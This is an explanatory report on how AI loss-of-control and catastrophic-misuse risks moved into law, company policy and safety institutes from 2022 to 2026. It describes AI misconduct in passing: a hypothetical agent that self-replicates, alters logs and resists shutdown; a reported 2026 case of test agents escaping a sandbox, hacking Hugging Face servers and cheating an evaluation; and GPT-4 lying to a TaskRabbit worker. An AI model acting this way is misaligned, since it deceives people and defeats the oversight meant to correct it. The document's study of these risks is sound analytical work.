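# How loss of control and catastrophic misuse of AI became governed risks after 2023

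## What the two risks are, and what it means for a risk to be covered

Loss of control and catastrophic misuse are two severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Loss of control means that AI systems come to act outside anyone's control and people cannot easily regain control. Catastrophic misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm, mainly through cyberattacks or through chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Before 2023, few governments or companies had rules, staff or tests for either risk. By the end of 2026, both appeared in company safety policies, summit declarations, European Union and US state law, and the work of government institutes that test AI models.

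Most of those rules and tests concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model evaluation is a systematic test, run before or after release, of what a model can do or tends to do. A safeguard is a measure to keep an AI system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks questions about making a nerve agent. These definitions follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

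### Loss of control

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its cloud servers. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) defines an agent as a system that works on its own to handle tasks for people. Training has rewarded this agent for keeping services running, and as a side effect it has learned to avoid being switched off. It copies itself to rented machines elsewhere, alters the logs its overseers read, and keeps running after the company shuts down the original. Engineers find several copies but cannot tell whether they have found them all.

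According to Bengio and colleagues, such a scenario requires three conditions at once. The system must have the necessary capabilities, in this case the ability to copy itself and mislead its monitors. It must have a propensity to use them against its operators. And people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, as the company did when it handed over the servers. A customer service chatbot with no access to computing infrastructure lacks that opportunity, whatever capabilities or propensities it gained in training.

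Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Definitions of loss of control also differ. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) compares two prominent ones. In the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU's AI Act, the risk arises when humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report uses a stricter definition, in which the system operates outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. An incident in which a developer lost the ability to shut down a model but regained it the same afternoon would meet only the EU definition.

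Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, went through the wider literature and found no agreed definition there either. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, that takes in a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief. Stix and colleagues proposed three degrees in place of a single line:

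- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, as with human extinction.

All of this concerns AI systems that actively undermine human control. People can also lose control passively and gradually, by relying on AI for too many decisions. Bengio and colleagues treat this passive form mostly as a separate issue of human autonomy. Its politics are also different, because it can happen without any system malfunctioning.

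### Catastrophic misuse

Now suppose a small group wants to start an epidemic. It has money and a rented laboratory, but none of its members has the training. They use an AI model to learn what they do not understand and to get past failures that would otherwise have ended the attempt. The harm comes from the group's intention, and the model supplies the skill the group lacked.

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons.

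Malicious uses of AI such as fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are common and do real damage, but they fall well short of a catastrophe such as an engineered epidemic. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, sets one legal boundary. Under the act, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

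### Where the risks differ and where they overlap

Misuse involves a person who intends the harm, whereas in the usual loss-of-control scenario nobody intends it, although the AI system may pursue a goal of its own. Intent matters because it changes which safeguards work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal accidental corruption, but someone who alters the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. Stopping a deliberate attacker requires cryptography and a secret key.

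AI safeguards also differ between the two risks. A developer can guard against misuse by screening users and refusing dangerous requests. Guarding against loss of control requires the developer to limit what the model can access, restrict what it may do without approval, and monitor its actions.

An AI agent that attacks computer systems on its own falls into both categories, and since July 2026 there has been a real case. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could hack. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging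 Face breach* (2026). They were looking for a way to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the incident a "warning shot" and stressed that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real-world systems during testing.

The incident took the form of a cyberattack, the usual means of misuse, but involved no malicious user whom a screening system could have caught. It was a failure of control, though a recoverable one, because OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and began stopping the test runs the same day. It probably counts as a deviation on the scale of Stix and colleagues. The agents kept up the intrusion for more than a week, across the systems of several companies, although Bengio and colleagues had written in February that sustained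 autonomous operation was beyond current systems and that models showing such behaviour in the laboratory usually failed in basic ways or got caught.

The two risks also overlap when a person deliberately instructs an AI system to escape human control, whether out of malice, a belief that humans should have less control over AI, or attachment to the system. SB 53 lists help with CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control together, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, so such cases do not have to be sorted into one risk or the other.

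### Five steps of coverage

A government or company can mention a risk and do nothing more about it, so coverage is a matter of degree. Five steps lead from a passing mention to a binding duty:

1. Someone names the risk in an official or company document.
2. Someone tests for it.
3. A threshold triggers a response, so that a given test result commits the developer to a specific action such as adding safeguards or delaying a release.
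4. A body with staff and money is responsible for the risk.
5. Someone with legal power can enforce the duty.

The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, named misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the risks of frontier AI. Governments can name a risk in this way and years can pass without anyone testing for it.

A company can notice a danger without being required to respond to it. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the company's network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, Axios reported. That decision depended on the judgement of whoever was on duty. Companies write thresholds into their safety policies to reduce that discretion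 in advance.

At the fourth step, the risk acquires what risk managers call an owner. The owner can be a safety institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks, even if it lacks the power to punish companies, which comes at the fifth step. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers must now report critical safety incidents, including some losses of control, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

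Some arrangements belong partly to two steps. The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but the chairs who drafted its safety chapter describe it, in a statement on the page *AI Act Documents*, as one way to comply with binding duties under the AI Act. A company that declines the Code still has those duties. Enforcement follows a separate schedule. Fattahi (2026), in a brief also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*, says the European Commission's enforcement powers begin on 2 August 2026.

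The steps also don't have to come in order. Legislators in Europe and the United States imposed duties concerning loss of control before experts had agreed on what the term covers. As a result, loss of control ranks high on the scale even though the tests for it are weak.

Privacy, a person's right to control how others access or process data about them, is an example of full coverage. In the EU it reaches the fifth and highest step of the scale. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, names the risk. Organisations must assess the impact of data processing that is likely to put people at high risk, and if they cannot reduce that risk they must consult a regulator before they start. Every member state has a data protection authority with its own staff and budget, which can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is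 higher. In May 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion. People's data still leaks despite full coverage, because the scale measures what institutions have taken on, not how well they succeed.

### Three senses of neglect

People who call a risk neglected may mean that researchers have written little about it, that policy documents leave it out, or that no institution has the job of dealing with it. Often a risk is neglected in one or two of these senses but not in all three.

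*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough count of how often research covers each risk. It collects 65 published classifications of AI risk and records which risks each one includes.

| Risk | Share of the 65 classifications |
|---|---|
| Leaks or inference of private information | 59% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% |
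| Risks from several AI agents interacting | 5% |

Similar numbers of classifications include privacy, misuse and loss of control, but institutions have treated these risks very unequally. By the time ChatGPT appeared, European regulators had been enforcing data protection rules for more than four years, while loss of control had no comparable regulator. The count records only whether a classification includes a risk, so it is a poor guide to the quality of the work behind it. The last row shows that only about one classification in twenty included risks like those in the July 2026 incident, in which agents that were supposed to work separately pooled their discoveries and divided up the work.

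Conversely, a risk can be left out of a policy document while authorities continue to govern it. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report addressed privacy. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, which excluded privacy. No data protection authority lost funding or staff as a result. Counts of how many documents mention a risk, and how many of those set out measures against it, are useful evidence about the first step of the scale but only indirect evidence about the fourth and fifth.

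Loss of control is the risk that has been studied longest without any office being responsible for it. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the concern in the early decades of computing. Research on it continues to grow, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a section to assessing loss-of-control risk. But including a risk in a research agenda does not oblige any official to act on what scientists find.

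### Timeline, November 2022 to December 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- November 2023: AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit.
- August 2024: The EU AI Act enters into force.
- February 2025: AI Action Summit in Paris.
- July 2025: Publication of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.
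- September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- July 2026: OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident.
- August 2026: Scheduled start of the European Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models.

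## How little was done about these risks before 2023

In the years before ChatGPT, institutions mostly worried that AI would be unfair, opaque or intrusive. Dozens of companies, governments and professional bodies recorded these concerns in guidelines for ethical AI.

### What the ethics guidelines covered

*Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) collected 84 of these documents, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2020) covered 22 major guidelines and recorded which issues each one discussed in at least a paragraph. Much the same principles dominated in both reviews. Dual use, in the last row, means that a technology can serve both peaceful and harmful ends.

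| Principle or issue | Share of 84 documents (2019 review) | Share of 22 guidelines (2020 review) |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 73% |
| Fairness and justice | 81% | 82% |
| Responsibility or accountability | 71% | 77% |
| Safety and avoiding harm | 71% | 73% |
| Privacy | 56% | 82% |
| Human oversight, control and auditing | no separate count | 55% |
| Dual use, military use and arms races | no separate count | 36% |

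When the documents in the larger review mentioned harm, they mostly meant discrimination, violations of privacy or bodily injury, so the safety figures do not mean that seven in ten guidelines dealt with catastrophes. Jobin and colleagues cite six documents that mention deliberate misuse through cyberwarfare and hacking. None of the eleven principles they identified was about keeping AI systems under control. The closest, freedom and autonomy, concerned matters such as consent and freedom from surveillance.

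Hagendorff noticed that the most popular principles were those for which engineers already had technical fixes. Several technology companies offered tools for reducing bias, and researchers had mathematical methods for protecting privacy, but no comparable tool existed for preventing loss of control.

Hagendorff also reported, wrongly, that none of the 22 guidelines discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. At least three did. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks from AI, and OpenAI's Charter of 2018 is about AGI from its first lines. Both are under 700 words, and Hagendorff's own rule counts even a brief mention in a guideline that short. The third, a White House report from 2016, raised the subject but concluded that long-term concerns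 about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy.

Researchers disagreed about how much it mattered that AI ethics guidelines omitted existential threats. The 2019 preprint of Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* described this as the most striking gap in the guidelines. The published version called AGI "purely speculative" and the omission justifiable, adding that "real" experts generally found the idea of strong AI rather absurd. A 2016 survey of researchers who had published at a leading machine learning conference does not support that claim about experts. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome such as human extinction, according to Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give more priority to research on minimising AI's risks,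 and 12% wanted less.

Even the principles found in nearly every guideline had little effect. Hagendorff concluded that the guidelines usually did not change what AI developers decided.

### Four official texts

Government documents carried more weight than ethics guidelines, but four of the most important from the period did not require anyone to test an AI model for loss of control or catastrophic misuse. These were a draft EU law, a British strategy, a US commission's report and a US standards agency's framework.

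The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, from April 2021, was the first draft of the AI Act. It would have regulated what the Commission called "specific uses of AI", which it sorted into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Software for screening job applicants, for example, was high-risk because it could harm people's fundamental rights. Its provider would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

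The EU's proposed AI Act was built around uses of AI, so it had no obvious place for a model that can do thousands of things, possibly including explaining how to grow a pathogen. The Commission also limited legal intervention to situations that already gave justified cause for concern or could reasonably be expected to do so in the near future. The proposal did not cover military AI, according to the Council of the EU's working paper *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021).

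The proposal required that a person be able to stop a high-risk system with a button or something similar. A stop button is enough for recruitment software, which cannot evade it, but would do little to stop a system that copies itself to other machines. Legislators added duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk only in later negotiations.

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) went furthest on loss of control. Ministers said they took the long-term risk of "non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, meaning AGI whose goals do not match human ones. They asked the Office for AI, a policy unit, to coordinate the assessment of long-term AI risks across government. They also wanted a system in place within six months to spot AI safety problems early. Over a longer period, officials were to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on anticipating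 and preventing catastrophic risks.

This meets the first step and part of the fourth on the five-step scale of coverage, because a named office had a task. But that task was a small part of the work of the Office for AI, which also had to deliver the rest of the strategy, from visas and health care to semiconductor supply chains. The document has more than 60 pages about making Britain "a global AI superpower", and it covers long-term risk on a single page, along with deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. The government said its first focus was the economic and social effects of existing systems.

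In the United States, Congress had set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to recommend ways to advance AI for national security and defence, a mandate quoted in NSCAI's *The Final Report* (2021). Its chapter on threats, NSCAI's *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, lists five:

- propaganda that AI generates and tailors to each recipient
- harvesting of personal data to track or coerce individuals
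- faster and stealthier cyberattacks
- attacks on AI systems themselves
- biotechnology, including pathogens that someone engineers with AI to be more lethal

This covers misuse more fully than either European text. The danger always comes from rival states and other adversaries, and none of the five threats is an AI system escaping its operators' control. But the commission was also concerned about human control of weapons, and recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only people can authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

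The last text from this period is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2023. ChatGPT had come out two months before, but the framework belongs to the earlier period because NIST had published drafts by then. It is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. It recommends that organisations safely halt development and deployment when catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. It also recommends being able to shut down or modify a system that departs from its intended behaviour. The framework does not specify which risks are catastrophic or how an organisation would identify them. NIST added the risks of chemical and biological weapons in a separate document on generative AI in 2024.

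### Misuse had institutions before it had AI rules

Governments had spent decades trying to stop people from causing mass harm, whatever tools they used. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned germ weapons since 1975. The Chemical Weapons Convention has been in force since 1997, and its inspectorate in The Hague employs several hundred people. Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre in 2016, and the United States created a cybersecurity agency in 2018. Scientists had also set rules for themselves. At Asilomar in California in 1975, biologists agreed on standards for work with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, credit that meeting with encouraging informed public discussion of the technology.

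The NSCAI could therefore point to existing policies on cyberattacks and engineered pathogens. It asked Congress to keep carrying out an earlier commission's recommendations on cyberattacks, and it asked the government to widen its National Biodefense Strategy. No earlier commission or strategy existed for loss of control.

Some of these institutions were weak. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that its annual budget of $1.4 million was smaller than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The institutions also dealt with weapons, materials and attackers, not AI models. Someone who made a nerve agent with a model's help would have committed the same crime as someone who used a textbook, and the company that built the model had no duty to find out whether it could give such help.

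Researchers had warned about that gap. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written by 26 authors from institutions including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI, predicted that AI would make attacks cheaper and easier to scale over about the next five years. Its examples included automated hacking, weaponized drones and personalized propaganda. It urged policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and asked researchers to consider the risks of some results before publishing them. The report said little about biological weapons, which later became central to company testing.

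A year later OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. It released that version in November 2019, nine months after announcing the model, and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI made both decisions itself, since no rule applied to either.

The most concrete warning came in 2022 from a small US drug-discovery company. Its researchers normally used an AI model to find promising medicines and avoid toxic molecules. For a conference on weapons and new technology, they had the model look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, including known chemical warfare agents. The researchers wrote that they had not considered such misuse before.

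The researchers listed the molecules but made none of them, and making them would have taken skill, equipment and ingredients, some of which governments control. But the experiment showed that specialists could turn an ordinary commercial tool to a dangerous purpose with little effort. It used a specialised model that only trained chemists would know how to use, so it did not test whether a chatbot could help a novice.

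### Loss of control had researchers but no regulator

No treaty, inspectorate or criminal law covered loss of control before 2023. A research community studied the risk, mostly in universities, non-profit organisations and a few AI companies.

In August 2022 the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 400 people worldwide were working directly on reducing the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters of them did technical research, and the others worked on policy, strategy and advocacy. The charity estimated spending on the problem at about $50 million in 2020. Sebastian Farquhar at the Centre for Effective Altruism had earlier estimated it at less than $10 million in 2016. By comparison, the UK Government reported investing more than £2.3 billion in AI between 2014 and 2021.

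These are rough figures from people who wanted the field to grow, and they depend on what counts as working on the problem. They would leave out a researcher who made image classifiers more reliable without thinking about loss of control, even though that work might have been useful.

The technical literature made such counting harder. Critch and Krueger wrote in June 2020 that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. Several AI safety agendas existed, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), but researchers tended to explain their work through smaller and more familiar problems. Critch and Krueger suggested that this was because computer scientists had no habit of writing about the possible harms of their work, films had made the subject look like science fiction, and most research that might help was also relevant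 to everyday safety, which offered more concrete examples. They proposed 29 research directions, including ways to safely shut a system down or hand its task back to people.

Advocates of AI policy were also divided. Stix and Maas described a "fuzzy split" between those working on present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those working on more distant and uncertain ones. The groups disagreed about how much evidence of a risk was needed to justify action, and about whether policy written at the time could still matter for much more advanced systems. Stix and Maas thought both groups exaggerated the conflict. They proposed that the groups cooperate on policies both wanted, without first agreeing on the reasons. Otherwise, they warned, policymakers might come to see experts as competing interest groups, and the chance to shape a young field would pass.

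Present harms had a great political advantage because people could point to victims. Stix and Maas observed that incidents of discrimination, secrecy and surveillance had driven changes in policy. They cited the backlash against a British algorithm for sorting visa applications, a law on AI in job interviews, and a Californian law that requires bots to identify themselves. People campaigning about loss of control before 2023 had no comparable case to cite, only arguments, thought experiments and laboratory examples of systems that pursued the wrong goal.

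### Were the risks neglected?

Institutions had done little, but counts from the AI Risk Repository suggest that the risks were familiar to people who studied AI. To build its first version, Slattery and colleagues searched academic databases, asked experts for suggestions and followed up references. From more than 17,000 records, they found 43 classifications of AI risk, which together contained over 700 risks, according to an announcement by MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. They then sorted the risks into 23 subdomains by starting from an existing classification and changing its categories whenever a risk did not fit.

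The average classification mentioned only 34% of the risks, or about eight. Nearly a quarter mentioned fewer than five, and even the most thorough one missed 30%. A risk could therefore be missing from two-thirds of the classifications without being unusually neglected.

By this standard, both risks were well covered. Of the 24 subdomains in the March 2025 version, the one for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm ranks third by share of classifications, behind unfair discrimination and privacy, and the one for AI pursuing its own goals ranks sixth. Other risks appear much less often: competitive pressure on developers to cut corners is in 21% of classifications, pollution of the information ecosystem in 16%, and the welfare of AI systems in 3%.

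These numbers don't measure how much attention either risk received before ChatGPT, because the repository includes classifications from after 2022, including the most comprehensive one, from 2024. The shares also change as the collection grows. Competitive pressure rose from 12% of classifications in the first version to 21% in the 2025 version, and some of that rise may be due to which documents the team added.

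The categories are also broader than loss of control and catastrophic misuse. A classification counts towards the misuse category's 57% even if it mentions only cheaper malware or only an army's autonomous weapons. The category for AI pursuing its own goals, at 48%, includes systems that merely exploit a loophole in their training without threatening anyone's control. A separate category, found in 25% of the classifications, covers dangerous capabilities such as developing weapons, deceiving people or spreading to other computers. It is closer to what companies and safety institutes later began to test for.

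## How the risks reached governments between November 2022 and November 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it soon became the fastest-growing technology product in history, according to HISTORY.com's *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Mohanty and Bharadwaj's *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) credits the launch with pushing policymakers to address AI's emerging risks.

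The first official action against ChatGPT concerned privacy. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI took the service offline in Italy for about four weeks. The authority could move fast because existing law already fully covered privacy. Governments still had to agree on what to write down about loss of control and catastrophic misuse, which took most of the year.

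### Outside tests of GPT-4

In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, and began recruiting outside experts to test it. It eventually engaged more than 50. In March 2023 it published their findings in a system card, part of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A system card describes a model's dangers and the developer's precautions.

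Some of the experts tested whether GPT-4 could help someone obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. They put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. It also named companies that were more likely to violate US export restrictions. But many answers were too vague to use, and long instructions tended to contain errors. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to people without scientific training and that access to it was not enough to produce a weapon, but nobody estimated how likely it was that anyone would try to produce one.

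The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation, tested GPT-4 for a risk closer to loss of control. ARC connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers wanted to know whether this system, given a cloud server and a little money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. They tested it on parts of that task, such as launching a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces.

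In one task, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asked them to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The exchange became famous, but overall ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. ARC had not been able to train the model further for these tasks and never had access to the final version, which was better at solving problems, so its findings did not settle what the released model could do.

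OpenAI called this risk "speculative". Its dozen areas of concern included weapons and risky emergent behaviour, along with false answers, privacy and economic effects. It admitted that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". No rule had required any of these tests. The idea that a model might replicate itself nevertheless appeared in official documents within months.

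### The pause letter and its critics

On 29 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter dated a week earlier, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter asks whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization" and says this decision should not be left to "unelected tech leaders". It also proposes lasting policies, including regulators dedicated to AI, liability for harm, and tracking of large pools of computing power.

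More than 1,100 people had signed the open letter by the first day, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, had also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The total later reached 31,810. A few early signatures were fake, including one in the name of Xi Jinping, and the institute began verifying new ones.

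No leading laboratory announced a pause. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that the British government published its AI plans the day the letter came out and promised to avoid "heavy-handed legislation which could stifle innovation". But some people had signed mainly to make slow-moving policymakers act. One of the letter's less noticed demands, tracking computing power, became US policy seven months later.

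Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a well-known 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, usually called *Stochastic Parrots*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, issued through the Distributed AI Research Institute, they replied that the harms were "real and present" and resulted from what people and corporations chose to do. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes the harms they had in mind:

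- exploitation of workers and theft of data to make products that enrich a few companies
- an explosion of synthetic media
- concentration of power in a few hands

They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, but thought that fearmongering about imagined digital minds overshadowed them.

Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had a different complaint. In research also cited in the letter, she argued that existing AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war and climate change by influencing people's decisions about them. AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks", she said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She accepted that the stakes could be existential but disputed how the disaster would come about.

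The argument most relevant to governments was about priorities. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need", according to AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause on training*. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Reuters that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. That is possible only if attention to one does not come at the expense of the other, which is partly an empirical question.

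### May 2023

Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May 2023 because he wanted to speak about AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on an employer. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), a set of proposals that campaigners first prepared for the 2023 AI summit, lists extinction among the risks Hinton resigned to warn about. He had not signed the pause letter and did not offer governments a programme.

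On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of four AI companies at the White House. On 16 May Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Their joint statement listed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Sunak's government kept the plans for light-touch regulation it had published eight weeks earlier, in March, but what it said about risk had changed.

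On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis, Amodei, Hinton and Bengio all signed. The pause letter had proposed a specific measure, which gave people who objected to that measure a reason not to sign. The new statement proposed no measure and did not mention how extinction might happen, so people who feared an engineered pandemic and people who feared a runaway AI system could both sign it.

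Critics repeated the objections from March. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) expressed more concern that AI would gradually damage society, as social media had. Dylan Baker, an engineer at Gebru's institute, called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. An essay in Scientific American pointed instead to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and software that cheats workers out of their wages.

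The charge of self-interest has some merit against company heads, who were warning about a product they were racing to build. It fits Hinton and Bengio less well, because Hinton had just resigned from Google and Bengio worked at a university.

### From statements to commitments

Britain announced a £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023. The sum was roughly twice what 80,000 Hours estimated was spent worldwide in 2020 on reducing existential risk from AI, but the taskforce also had an industrial purpose, as ministers wanted Britain to have its own capability in foundation models and to use them widely. In June they appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to run it. In an essay that spring, which Miotti quotes, Hogarth had written that "God-like AI" could be "a force beyond our control or understanding". By September the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce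 and worked mainly on safety.

Sunak announced in June that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. In September the government published an introduction to the summit, which would focus on two risks, misuse and loss of control. Two years earlier, the UK's AI strategy had mentioned both on the same page as deepfakes.

The Biden administration had meanwhile obtained promises from the companies. On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments. They would have insiders and independent experts test new models before release, share information about dangers with one another and with governments, and protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The tests were to cover:

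- whether a model makes it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- whether it can find and exploit flaws in software
- what it can do when connected to other systems, including control of physical equipment
- whether it can copy itself
- societal risks such as bias and discrimination

Four months after ARC's test, seven companies had promised the US government that they would test their models for the ability to self-replicate. Eight more joined in September. The promise to test applied only to models more powerful than the best then available, and the document included no inspections or penalties.

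Four days after the White House announcement, Amodei testified in the Senate. According to Miotti, Amodei said that within two to three years there would likely be AI systems that would let many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks.

### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Biden made part of this a legal duty. Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official text of Executive Order 14110, introduces the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gives three examples: substantially helping non-experts to make or obtain CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically, and permitting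 "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing such models or planning to. There was no agreed way to measure the dangerous abilities directly, so the order used computing power as a stand-in until the Department of Commerce developed a better measure.

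| What a company had to report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A model trained on general data | more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations in training |
| A computing cluster in one data centre | capacity of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take just under 12 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train GPT-4, a fifth of the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, so the order was aimed at the next generation of models. The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because a small specialised model might be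 dangerous in a way that a general model of the same size would not be.

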